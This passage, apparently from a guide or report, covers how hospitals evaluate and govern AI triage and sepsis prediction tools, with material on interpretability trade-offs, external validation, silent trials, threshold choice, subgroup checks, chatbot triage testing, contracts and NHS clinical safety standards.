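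Testing the model on past patients would not have revealed the problem. Patients with asthma in the test data had received the same intensive care, so predicting that they would survive improved the model's score. This is a strong reason to examine how a model makes its predictions before using it.

The asthma case is a weaker reason to reject every black box. Developers who averaged SHAP values over thousands of patients might also have noticed that asthma lowered the score, though they could not have counted on it. Even a readable model helps only if someone recognises the fault. Any doctor would find the asthma rule strange, but other distortions are less obvious. Caruana advises being suspicious of sudden jumps in risk at round numbers, which almost always come from human habits or policies. For example, doctors may treat patients more intensively once a measurement passes such a number.

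### What readability costs at triage

Caruana, Koch and colleagues acknowledged that simple readable models, including logistic regression, are often significantly less accurate than boosted trees. A study by the Mayo Clinic researchers who also tested provider identity shows the size of this loss at triage. In *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction*, Brown, Marostica and colleagues (2026) trained six models to predict hospital admission from 23 inputs available at triage. They trained the models on 620,729 visits to emergency departments in Arizona, Florida and Minnesota, and tested them on 183,789 visits from the following year.

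The best model was CatBoost, which uses boosted trees. Here are its results and those of logistic regression, converted to 1,000 visits:

| | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.870 | 0.802 |
| Flagged, of 323 patients admitted | 255 | 236 |
| Flagged, of 677 patients sent home | 149 | 187 |

Logistic regression missed 19 more admissions and raised 38 more false alarms. A department would notice the difference, and if readability were the cause, that would be a lot of accuracy to give up for it.

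Some of the gap probably has other causes. Brown and colleagues tuned the settings of the boosted-tree models but did little to tune logistic regression. They also gave it the type of complaint as a code number. Suppose back pain is 3, chest pain is 4 and cough is 5. Logistic regression then has to assume that risk rises or falls steadily from 3 to 5, which makes no clinical sense. Giving each complaint its own weight would avoid this and keep the model just as readable.

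Missing measurements are another likely cause. Logistic regression received the typical value wherever a vital sign was missing, while CatBoost could work with missing values directly. Filling in the missing values lowered XGBoost's AUC from 0.848 to 0.837. The better XGBoost model still scored 0.022 below CatBoost, about a third of the difference between CatBoost and logistic regression, although nobody can read either XGBoost or CatBoost.

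The study did not include an additive model. An additive model with curves for the vital signs and a separate weight for each complaint might close most of the gap, but only a test on the same patients could show this.

Results elsewhere are mixed. In the Luzhou data, logistic regression scored only 0.010 below XGBoost. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) cites a readable stroke model that matched the most accurate algorithms. But Brown and colleagues cite a multicentre study in which boosted trees predicted admission better than logistic regression.

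Researchers have also built readable scores for emergency patients. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, give the Score for Emergency Risk Prediction as an example of a model that is easy to understand and performs very well. Brown and colleagues mention an earlier admission model that reached an AUC of 0.825 with only eight inputs. That figure can't be fairly compared with CatBoost's 0.870, because the patients were different and admission may have been easier or harder to predict among them. A fair comparison would test a well-built readable model and a black box on the same visits.

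Even a fair comparison of AUCs would not show whether a model's predicted percentages are accurate. CatBoost had the best AUC in the Mayo Clinic study, yet it consistently overestimated the chance of admission. When it predicted a 50% chance, the actual chance was about one in three. Brown and colleagues corrected this with a simple formula, which left the AUC unchanged. A bed manager who planned from the uncorrected percentages would have kept too many beds free.

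The table also does not show whether anyone would be better off. Finding 19 more future admissions helps patients only if staff request a bed sooner and one is available. The study did not test whether this would happen or how clinicians would respond to the explanations.

### Where simplicity runs out

Grote supports readable models but thinks their appeal can hide some difficulties. Regression models and decision trees are unlikely to match deep neural networks at analysing images. A large decision tree can also be hard to follow, so choosing a simpler type of model does not guarantee that people can read it. He cites research in which people struggled to spot faults in quite simple models because they were given too much information.

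For images, Grote is more hopeful about networks with a readable part built in. His main example is a network for mammograms that compares the edge of a lump with typical edges, which it learned partly from radiologists' markings. Radiologists reached an AUC of 0.91, and the network was about seven points lower. Grote calls this close, which seems generous, since the gap is about as wide as the one between CatBoost and logistic regression. He also says it is unclear how the network compares with an unrestricted one, so the readable part's effect on accuracy is unknown.

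He also doubts that there is a clear line between a built-in explanation and one added afterwards. If a network highlights regions of an image, the highlighting may be about as faithful whether it comes from the last layers or from a separate step. A supplier could call a network "interpretable by design" because it produces something much like a heat map, so a buyer should ask what a person can read in the model.

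Grote still prefers a model with well-understood, stable behaviour to one that performs very well in some conditions and fails badly in others. He expects constrained models to perform more reliably in new hospitals, because some of the most impressive results come from models that fit the data used to rank them too closely. He says this is an empirical claim that better black boxes could prove wrong.

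### The case for evidence that it works

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended black-box models by pointing to medicine's experience with treatments whose mechanisms were unknown.

In Grote's account, London argues that medicine often has treatments that work before anyone can correctly explain why, and that explanations based on incomplete knowledge are often misleading. Machine-learned models make this problem worse because they pick up associations, not causes. London concludes that health services should judge models as they judge other treatments, preferably by randomised trial, and tolerate opacity in models that pass.

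Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion about software that supports decisions on individual patients. People hope that explanations will build trust and reduce bias. Ghassemi and colleagues think rigorous validation is a more direct way to do both, and they caution against requiring models in clinical use to be explainable.

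Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2021 that explanations can do harm. A doctor who reads an unfaithful post-hoc explanation feels that she understands the black box, which they call "ersatz understanding". They think she would do better to treat the software like an approved drug. She may know nothing about the drug's trials, but she has good grounds to prescribe it because regulators and other experts have examined it.

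The main reply is that a drug contains the same molecule in every hospital, whereas a model's performance may change. A triage model depends on how staff record complaints, which patients attend and how the record system handles missing values. Its supplier can also replace it overnight with an update. Grote notes that a model can perform differently in another hospital in the same city. He cites an eye-screening model that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

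This reply shows that one trial is not enough, but not that reading a model can replace a trial. A points score also fails when the thermometer feed changes from Fahrenheit to Celsius, but staff can find the fault more quickly because they can see which row of the chart has gone wrong.

The comparison with drugs also implies a standard of evidence that few products have met. Babic and colleagues reported that most AI devices had reached the American market after their manufacturers showed that they were substantially equivalent to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial. A buyer who trusts such a device as she would a new drug may be assuming trial evidence that does not exist.

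The philosophers Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma offered a broader version of the argument in 2021. They would accept a black box on the basis of validation, tests of whether small changes disrupt its performance, its record in earlier use, and expert knowledge. A manager could gather all four for a triage tool. Grote objects that the conditions are too vague for her to know when she has enough evidence. Durán and Jongsma define a reliable model as one more likely to be right than an unreliable one, so a model only slightly better than a bad one would qualify.

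The pneumonia case is difficult for anyone who relies on outside evidence alone, because the team found the danger to patients with asthma by reading a rule. London asks for evidence about patients' health as well as accurate predictions, and a randomised trial could have detected extra deaths among these patients, but only after they had happened.

There is also a legal objection, because a triage tool, unlike a drug, may determine which patients receive care. *Machine learning in medicine* argues that software may start to make some high-risk decisions in place of clinicians, which raises questions of liability that methods for assessing drugs do not fully cover.

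### The case for partial explanations

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate the black box, but argue that an approximation can still be useful. Scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false, and a doctor may likewise learn from an imperfect explanation how a tool tends to respond when a patient's details change. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations improved people's ability to predict such responses.

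Hatherley and colleagues also cite a study in which radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher when they saw heat maps as well as the AI's output. Those with heat maps were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. The result is more favourable than most in the research on clinicians' decisions, where the average gain was small. Hatherley and colleagues want more research into when explanations help.

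Hatherley and colleagues next argue that people's explanations are also unreliable. An experienced doctor may give a reason that does not match how she reached her diagnosis, and her colleagues still rely on it. They see no reason to hold software to a higher standard.

One difference is that colleagues can question the doctor, and she has to answer for what she said. Another appears in Hatherley and colleagues' own example of a manager who turns down a proposal because he fears it would affect his job, but says there is no money. Lack of money is a good reason for refusing, but it doesn't help anyone predict what he will do, because he would still refuse if the money became available. A triage tool creates the same problem if it displays "no chest pain" as the reason for a score that would have been just as low with chest pain, because the nurse would wrongly expect chest pain to raise it.

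Hatherley and colleagues suggest ways to limit the harm, such as making staff record their own judgement before they see the AI's advice or wait 30 seconds for it. Recording a judgement first might suit triage, but the wait would add two and a half hours to the morning of a receptionist who confirms 300 requests.

The most important argument for explanations is that clinicians have to account for their decisions. Lim and colleagues describe a doctor who favours one treatment when a black box with an excellent record recommends another. She can ignore it and knowingly take the option that is more likely to be wrong, or follow it and act against her own judgement without knowing where that judgement failed. If she follows it, "the AI model said so" is an incomplete account of her decision, although Lim and colleagues leave open whether it might sometimes be enough.

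Explanations could help her out of this position, but Lim and colleagues count only those that closely match how the model reached its result. They compare a language model that justifies another model's decisions to a skilled rhetorician whom a doctor has hired to defend whatever she does. Their argument therefore supports readable models better than it supports the loose approximations that Hatherley and colleagues defend. They also accept that explanations may be less valuable in emergencies, where the time spent thinking about one could do more harm than the explanation does good.

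A triage nurse can give a reasonable account of a decision without knowing the model's reasons. She might write, "The tool rated him low-risk. I know it misses about a third of urgent patients, so I checked his pulse and breathing myself, and both were normal." A patient or an inquiry can see from this what she relied on and how much. To write it, she needs reliable error rates and time to examine the patient, but not a SHAP chart.

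### Which position fits which decision

Staff need the least insight into the model when the queue is low-stakes. Suppose a tool sorts a GP surgery's requests for sick notes and repeat prescriptions, and staff read every one by the end of the day. A wrong ranking delays a request by a few hours. Evidence that the tool works is enough, and a quoted phrase from the request can help staff spot mistakes. The queue stops being low-stakes if patients can report chest pain in the same form, or if staff sometimes leave the bottom of the list until the next day.

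Forecasting demand for beds is similar, and Brown and colleagues suggest that it may be the easiest use of their model to adopt. A bed manager needs an accurate total and has little use for the reasons behind each patient's score.

A model should be readable if its threshold is used to deny care. Babic and colleagues make this exception to their own argument, using the example of software that predicts kidney damage to decide who is eligible for a limited number of dialysis machines. They would want the rules made public in advance, even if that meant using a less accurate model. Patients could then see what counted against them, and the public could debate the rules before anyone was denied dialysis.

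Losing accuracy harms patients too, since a less accurate model gives some places to people who need them less. The service should therefore measure the loss by testing the best readable model it can obtain against the black box on its own patients. It also has to check the label, which is the outcome the model is trained to predict. The American algorithm that predicted health care costs would have been just as unfair if it had been a one-page points score, although somebody might have noticed the problem sooner.

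For an emergency department's main triage tool, a readable model is also the better starting point. Its inputs are mostly vital signs, age and type of complaint, and Babic and colleagues agree that complex models may have little advantage on a few structured measurements. A readable model also suits staff who are short of time, because senior clinicians can study the whole model before it goes live and the nurse does not have to interpret a new explanation for every patient. If a black box proves clearly better at finding urgent patients, the department would need a strong reason to refuse it.

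A black-box skin-lesion classifier may have no interpretable alternative of similar accuracy. If so, refusing every black box would mean giving up whatever benefit the classifier offers. Babic and colleagues take this view of a neural network that detects abnormal heart rhythms, where they think accuracy matters more than understanding. Heat maps can still help developers check whether a classifier relies on shortcuts, such as the presence of a ruler, which dermatologists tend to place beside suspicious moles. The decision to use the classifier should rest on how many cancers it misses among patients like those it will serve, photographed with their clinics' cameras.

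## Testing a tool from the outside

A hospital can count the urgent patients a tool misses without seeing its code, as long as it has the tool's output for each patient and a reliable record of what happened to that patient afterwards. People who think reliability is enough to justify using a black box base their case entirely on these counts. The counts are just as necessary for a readable model, because staff may understand every row of a points score that still misses too many patients.

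A hospital usually tests the tool on old records first. It then runs the tool on current patients with the output hidden, chooses a threshold, checks the results for different groups, and introduces the tool in a way that allows a fair comparison. The early steps are cheap and expose no patient to the tool's mistakes. A hospital that skips them may discover the same faults only after they have harmed patients.

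### Running the tool on last year's patients

In a retrospective test, analysts give the tool the information that staff had about past patients at triage, then compare its scores with what happened to those patients. For example, they could take 10,000 visits from last year, find the patients who died or went to intensive care within 72 hours, and count how many of them the tool would have flagged. This is external validation, as long as the developers used none of those patients' records to build the model.

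The analysts have to remove anything that entered the record after triage. If they leave in a blood test that came back two hours later, they will overestimate how well the tool can perform at the front desk. They should also choose the outcome measure themselves, because the supplier's label may be a poor guide to who was ill.

The best-known test of this kind concerned sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage the organs. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health record software, sells a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals were using it when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked its scores against what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Here is what they found at an alert threshold of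 6:

| | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| Sepsis occurred | 2,552 |
| Sepsis occurred and the model raised an alert | 843 (33%) |
| Sepsis occurred and the model raised no alert | 1,709 (67%) |
| Any alert, right or wrong | 6,971 (18% of all stays) |

The AUC was only 0.63. About one alert in eight was correct, and many of the correct ones came too late to be useful. Wong, Otles and colleagues found that only 183 of the patients the model flagged had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics. An alert might therefore have sped up treatment for about one in every 38 patients flagged.

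Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes much of the gap to how Epic labelled sepsis cases. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had counted the illness as starting when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. If a doctor orders antibiotics at 2 p.m. and the score jumps at 2:05, a careless test would credit the model with detecting sepsis that the doctor already suspected. The Michigan team left out scores from after the clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on a definition of sepsis that matters less to patients and hospitals.

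This first version was a form of logistic regression, so its opacity came from secrecy rather than complexity. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, in Healthcare IT News, reports that this opacity concerned the researchers. The model's inputs included antibiotics. If hospitals had been able to read the weights, somebody might have asked why the model was predicting infection partly from a treatment that doctors give when they suspect it.

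In tests elsewhere, the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital could therefore have found a published study to support almost any opinion of the model, and would have learned more from its own records.

### Running it silently on live patients

Old records are tidier than the data a tool receives at the triage desk, where a nurse may type in the vital signs ten minutes late or the patient's history may not have loaded. In a silent trial, the tool scores patients as they arrive while staff cannot see the output, so the hospital learns how well the tool works under these conditions before anyone relies on it.

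Hiding the output also keeps it from changing the outcomes used to judge the tool. Researchers often define sepsis partly by what doctors do, such as sending a sample to look for infection and giving antibiotics. If a visible alert prompts a doctor to do both, the patient may meet the definition because of the alert, and evaluators would count the alert as a correct prediction. In triage, a visible alert could instead make the tool look less accurate. It might bring a patient treatment in time to keep her out of intensive care, and evaluators would then count the alert as a false alarm.

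Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which examined 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems after the second version of Epic's tool had begun raising alerts. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care, so only the old version ran in the background. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests that the new alerts had not changed the number of cases much. A hospital buying its first tool can more easily test it silently, because nobody depends on its alerts yet.

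The second version did better than the first at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. The switch from logistic regression to boosted trees may explain part of the improvement, but Epic also changed the label and the inputs.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes version 2 as trained on each hospital's own patients. Two hospitals with the same product and version number may therefore have different models, which is another reason for each to run its own test.

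A silent trial would also reveal a weakness in a tool's scores during the first hour, a period that matters a great deal at triage. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that hour unless a full blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met its definition within the first hour and had no blood count, so Wong, Currey and colleagues left them out of the analysis. At a threshold they reported, the tool found 60% of the remaining patients, which is about 42% of all patients with sepsis.

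Nurses continue to triage as usual during a silent trial, so it can also compare the tool with them. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a health system in New York, made this comparison at seven hospitals, covering nearly 50,000 visits in two months. The Becker's Hospital Review article *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* reports that adding the predictions of more than 500 nurses did not significantly improve the model's forecasts of who would be admitted. That is impressive, but the test concerned admissions, whereas a nurse's main task is to recognise who is in danger.

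### Choosing the threshold

Suppose an emergency department sees 200 patients a day and runs a silent trial for 50 days. Of the 10,000 patients, 200 are critically ill. At the supplier's suggested threshold, the tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 160 of the critically ill patients and misses 40. It also flags 980 patients who are not critically ill, so 14% of its 1,140 flags are correct, which is its positive predictive value.

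The department can use the same 50 days of scores to try other thresholds. All these figures are invented:

| | Lower threshold | Supplier's threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 80% | 90% | 96% |
| Critically ill patients found | 180 | 160 | 120 |
| Critically ill patients missed | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| False alarms | 1,960 | 980 | 392 |
| Positive predictive value | 8% | 14% | 23% |
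| Flags a day | 43 | 23 | 10 |

Moving from the higher threshold to the supplier's finds 40 more patients and adds 588 false alarms, or about 15 for each extra patient. Moving to the lower threshold finds another 20 patients but adds 980 false alarms, or 49 for each extra patient. If a nurse needs ten minutes to check a flag, the lower threshold requires about seven hours of nursing time a day. A department with a spare senior nurse might accept that. In a department without one, the flags would probably go unchecked, so the extra sensitivity would have no practical benefit.

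The supplier can't make this choice, because it doesn't know how many nurses are on duty.

The number of critically ill patients matters as well. If the department's managers install the tool at an urgent care centre where only 100 of every 10,000 patients are critically ill, it will find 80 of them and raise 990 false alarms. The positive predictive value falls from 14% to about 7.5%, although the tool works exactly as before. In general,

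$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times p}{\text{sensitivity}\times p+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of patients who are critically ill. A manager can put a supplier's sensitivity and specificity into this formula, along with her own figure for $p$, and estimate how many false alarms to expect before she signs anything.

In practice, sensitivity at a given threshold changes between hospitals too. To find 60% of sepsis cases with Epic's second version, Wong, Currey and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 in Michigan and at 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have found fewer than 60% of its cases. Even with sensitivity fixed at 60%, positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 26%.

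Suppliers can also count alerts in a way that flatters the model. The usual method counts a patient as detected if any of her scores crosses the threshold before she develops sepsis. The typical patient at Michigan received 93 scores, which gave the model many chances. By that method, 13% of flagged patients had sepsis. But a nurse responds to an alert at a particular moment, and only about one in 69 of the scores above the threshold came within four hours of sepsis. Software can silence repeat alerts for the same patient for a period such as eight hours, which reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

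### Checking each group of patients

In the invented trial, the tool found 80% of critically ill patients. Suppose 20 of the critically ill patients belonged to one ethnic minority and the tool found 16 of them. That is also 80%, but the matching rate alone doesn't show that the tool treats this group fairly.

Twenty patients are too few to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true sensitivities reasonably compatible with the result, runs from roughly 58% to 92%. For the other 180 critically ill patients, of whom the tool found 144, it runs from about 74% to 85%. From this trial, the department could not rule out that the tool would, over the long run, miss two in five critically ill minority patients but only one in five of the others.

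To estimate the tool's sensitivity for this group to within about 5 percentage points, the department would need around 250 critically ill patients from the group. With 20 such patients in every 10,000 visits, that would take about 125,000 visits, or nearly two years, and the supplier would probably have updated the software by then.

Real hospitals have the same difficulty. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked the second version of Epic's sepsis model by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those they expected from each group's sepsis rate. But at MetroHealth in Cleveland, 103,818 encounters included only 30 Asian patients with sepsis and 7 from the racial groups that the study combined as "other". If a model found four of those seven, the 95% confidence interval for the share of cases it detects would run from 25% to 84%.

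Pooling results across hospitals makes estimates for small patient groups more precise. The four health systems together had 198 Asian patients with sepsis, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 60% to within about 7 percentage points. Hospitals can pool results by sharing only counts of how many patients each tool found and missed, without exchanging patient records. But a pooled average can hide a problem at one hospital.

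A small trial can still expose a large failure. If the tool had found only 8 of the 20 minority patients, the interval would be 22% to 61%, well below the range for everyone else, and the department should not switch the tool on until it knows why. False alarms are easier to compare than missed patients, because most patients are not critically ill. With 1,000 visits from the group in the trial, the department could estimate the tool's specificity for that group to within about 2 points.

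An honest report of the first result would therefore be "16 of 20 found, but 20 patients are too few to rule out a serious gap". A supplier who reports "no significant difference between ethnic groups" may be describing the same 20 patients.

### Introducing the tool so that somebody can tell whether it helped

A silent trial cannot show what staff will do with the flags, so the hospital has to switch the tool on and compare patients' care with and without it.

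The simplest comparison is between results before and after a tool is introduced. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, studied the finances of three American emergency departments that had introduced an AI triage tool. Their data covered 170,723 visits in the 180 days before the change and the 180 days after it. They measured revenue directly and modelled the financial effect of moving patients through the department faster.

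That is useful to a finance director, but the tool may not be what made care faster. A new rota or an extra doctor could have the same effect. So could the season, unless the two periods cover the same months of different years. A department that switches a tool on in spring will probably have shorter queues by summer even if the tool does nothing. Levin, Steinhart and a third author, Jeremiah Hinson, worked at a company, Danaher Diagnostics. That does not make the results wrong, but a buyer would want to see them repeated by a team with no commercial interest.

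A staggered introduction gives better evidence at little extra cost. Suppose a health service has six emergency departments and switches the tool on in one more each month, in random order. Each month, the departments without the tool can be compared with those already using it. If waits fall everywhere in June, the cause is probably the season, but if they fall only where the tool is on, the tool is a more likely cause.

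The average wait is a poor main measure, because a tool could shorten it by sending sick people home. Better measures would be how long critically ill patients waited for a doctor, and how many low-priority patients came back within three days, went to intensive care or died. The health service should also decide beforehand what result would make it switch the tool off, because almost any result can look acceptable once staff are used to the tool and the service has paid for it.

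Few published studies have got this far. The October 2026 review by Ashour and El-Banna could combine only four studies of AI triage for adults at risk of deterioration or critical illness. Their pooled AUC was 0.874, with a 95% prediction interval (the range expected for a similar study in a new place) of 0.803 to 0.922. The four results varied far more than chance would explain, so even that range is uncertain. The evidence on children came from two studies. In four studies that compared an AI model with another method on the same patients, the AI model's AUC was higher by 0.065 to 0.120.

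The review also projects that such accuracy might mean 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 emergency visits. This projection rests on assumed thresholds and illness rates, and no hospital has observed these results. If they held, the trade-off would be excellent, much better than any in the invented table. A buyer's own retrospective test and silent trial would help to fill the gaps in calibration and external validation that the review found.

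### Designed cases and the ChatGPT Health test

Some products are used without appearing in hospital records. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health version of its chatbot, on 7 January 2026. Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes the company as saying the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". OpenAI also said it could recommend how urgently to see a clinician, which is a form of triage.

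Outsiders can test such a system by writing cases and submitting them. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), from the Mount Sinai medical school and elsewhere, began doing this two days after ChatGPT Health launched. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, they wrote 30 scenarios, each in a version with symptoms only and a version with test results or examination findings. They submitted each of the 60 cases in 16 variants, which changed the patient's race or sex, added a barrier to care, or added a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", and collected 960 responses. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels, from staying at home to going to the emergency department now. Three doctors had already decided the right answer.

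In the clear-cut emergencies, the chatbot chose too low a level in 33 of 64 responses, or 52%. All 33 recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The press widely reported the 52% figure, which readers could easily take to mean that the chatbot misses half of all emergencies.

The test cannot support that reading, because the 64 responses came from only two emergencies, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check with strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the main artery, the chatbot got all 128 responses right. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, an anonymous reviewer objects that if the variants hardly affect the answers, the researchers have not really tested the system 960 times. Another reviewer doubts that real patients write like the doctors who composed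 the cases.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, pursued these objections with an experiment. They gave the same 60 cases to six other language models, without the 16 variants, and changed the wording of the question and the form of the answer. For the four emergency cases (two illnesses, each with and without test results), they found these rates of under-triage:

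| | Model had to choose a letter | Model answered in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 21% | 50% |

The free-text answers did worse mainly because of the scoring. With the rewritten cases, every supposed miss fell into the "24 to 48 hours" category. But the models had typically told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high, and the scale had no level for that advice. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers also disagreed that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues, however, write that no experienced clinician would delay in such a case.

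This criticism also has limits. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. The models generated new answers for each format, so some of the difference between formats may come from the advice itself. In an earlier version of their paper, they attributed the failures to format rather than the models' ability, but they withdrew that claim in the current version. The criticism is still a good reason not to quote 52% as a failure rate for ChatGPT Health or any other chatbot.

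The choice of cases can also make a system look safer than it is. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* included five emergencies, and ChatGPT sent all five to the emergency department. The NHS 111 online symptom checker missed one, a sudden rise in eye pressure, and offered a call from a nurse instead. Judged by that study alone, ChatGPT looks safer than the NHS checker.

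Designed cases work better for finding faults than for measuring how often they occur. The most worrying result in the Mount Sinai test came from a pair of cases about a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner offering a crisis line appeared in all 16 variants when the case described only his symptoms, but in none when the researchers added normal blood results. The answer format was the same in both versions, so the objections to the 52% figure do not explain the difference. Across 14 such cases, the banner appeared in only four.

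A hospital can apply the same method to its own tool. It can submit pairs of cases that differ in one detail, including some where the detail should not matter, such as a friend's reassurance, and some where it should. The testers should write down the right answer for each case before they see the tool's, and enter the cases through the screen that staff or patients will use. If the tool can recommend same-day care, the scoring should include that category.

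### Failures that testing misses

A fault might affect only one patient in 5,000, perhaps those who take a particular combination of medicines. A trial of 10,000 patients would include two of them on average, and there is about a 14% chance that it would include none. Even if the trial included two and the tool missed both, they would not stand out among the 40 missed patients. A run of 300 test cases without a mistake is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%, which could mean two failures a day in a department that sees 200 patients a day.

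Testers can design cases to cover rare combinations, but only the combinations they think to try. In the pneumonia project, a tester who had not read the rule about asthma would have had no particular reason to write a pair of cases that differed only in whether the patient had asthma.

The tests also cover only the kinds of patients included in them. If nobody in the trial was pregnant, spoke Polish or was under five, the hospital has no evidence of how the tool performs for such patients, however good the overall figures are. It can withhold scores for these groups until it has that evidence. The results also apply only to the version tested, so the hospital has to keep measuring after launch.

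Outside testing is weakest at finding the reason for an error. The Mount Sinai researchers found that adding normal blood results made the crisis banner disappear, but they would have to test a reassuring scan, a longer message and a mention of a family doctor separately to learn whether any of them did the same. The Michigan test showed that the sepsis model performed badly, but the researchers needed to know how Epic had defined and timed sepsis to work out why. A hospital that finds a fault in a closed tool can stop using it for the patients concerned, but it needs the supplier to correct the fault.

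## Governing an opaque tool in service

Outside tests show how one version of a tool performed on one set of patients. After launch, the supplier can update the software, the patients can change, and staff can get used to accepting whatever the screen shows. If nobody on site can explain a score, the hospital has to control the tool through the supplier contract, rules for staff and its own counts of patient outcomes.

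### What to write into the contract

A hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs. These terms address different sources of opacity:

| Term | What the hospital can do with it | Source of opacity |
|---|---|---|
| Access to logs and scores | Count missed patients and false alarms itself | Complexity, because analysts can judge results without following the calculation |
| Notice of updates and a right to retest | Compare the old and new versions before the new one goes live | Change |
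| Results for each patient group, as counts | See which patients the tool misses most often | Complexity, and secrecy if only the supplier has the data |
| Audit under a confidentiality agreement | Have an independent expert examine the label, rules and test results | Secrecy |
| Help with incident investigations | Have the supplier rerun a patient's record with one input changed | Complexity and secrecy |
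| Exit without loss of data | Change supplier and keep the evidence | None directly, but a hospital that cannot leave will struggle to enforce the other terms |

A supplier may offer a dashboard instead of the logs. Dashboard totals are little use for finding missed patients, because analysts cannot match them to what happened to each person. Analysts need one row per patient, showing the score, the threshold, the software version and the inputs as the tool received them. Suppose a nurse enters a breathing rate of 16, the tool gives a low score, and the nurse corrects the rate to 26 ten minutes later. The patient's record now shows 26, so analysts need the log to explain the low score.

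The case for retesting updates is strong. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, describes an update to software that measures lung nodules on chest scans. When staff compared the old and new versions on the same scans, the number of nodules differed in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured size differed enough to change the follow-up. Staff noticed the discrepancies only after the update was in use. With a right to retest, a hospital can make the same comparison before putting an update into use.

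A workable contract clause on updates might require the supplier to give 30 days' notice, provide a test copy of the new version and let the hospital keep the old one while it investigates a problem. Urgent security fixes need an exception, with retesting afterwards. A supplier whose model retrains continuously would have to release it in fixed, numbered versions to comply.

The hospital has to tell the supplier about its own changes too. In another case from the Royal College of Radiologists, a breast screening site upgraded its mammography software, and the AI tool began flagging nearly 50% of studies for recall, three times its earlier rate. The upgrade had altered the contrast and processing of the images, though the AI itself had not changed. A new threshold brought the recall rate back to an acceptable level.

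A confidential audit is a reasonable response to a supplier that cites trade secrets. The auditor can tell the hospital whether the label is suitable without revealing the model's weights. For a large neural network, the audit should focus on the label, the timing of the inputs and the training population rather than the weights.

The contract should also name the company responsible for each duty. The Royal College of Radiologists notes that the logs and dashboards may come from a platform supplier instead of the company that made the model. If neither contract assigns responsibility for keeping the logs, each company can refer the hospital to the other.

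### The hazard log and the safety case

English health organisations already have a method for managing software they cannot read. It consists of two standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that use their products. The current versions, 4.2 and 3.2, date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

Both standards start from a hazard log. Here is an invented entry for a triage tool:

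An update to the triage tool could sharply increase the number of flags and lead nurses to dismiss them without checking, so a patient with sepsis could wait three hours. The controls for this hazard are to retest the tool before releasing an update, count flags daily, and let the nurse in charge return to manual triage. With these controls, the remaining risk is moderate.

Someone who knows how the department works and what could go wrong there can write this entry without understanding the model. The log then becomes part of the evidence in the clinical safety case, which is the argument that the system is safe enough to use.

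A Clinical Safety Officer is responsible for this work and signs it off. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains that the officer must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration and suitable training. The manufacturer's officer signs off the product, and the hospital's officer signs off its use there, including the local settings. A hospital therefore cannot file the supplier's safety case as its own.

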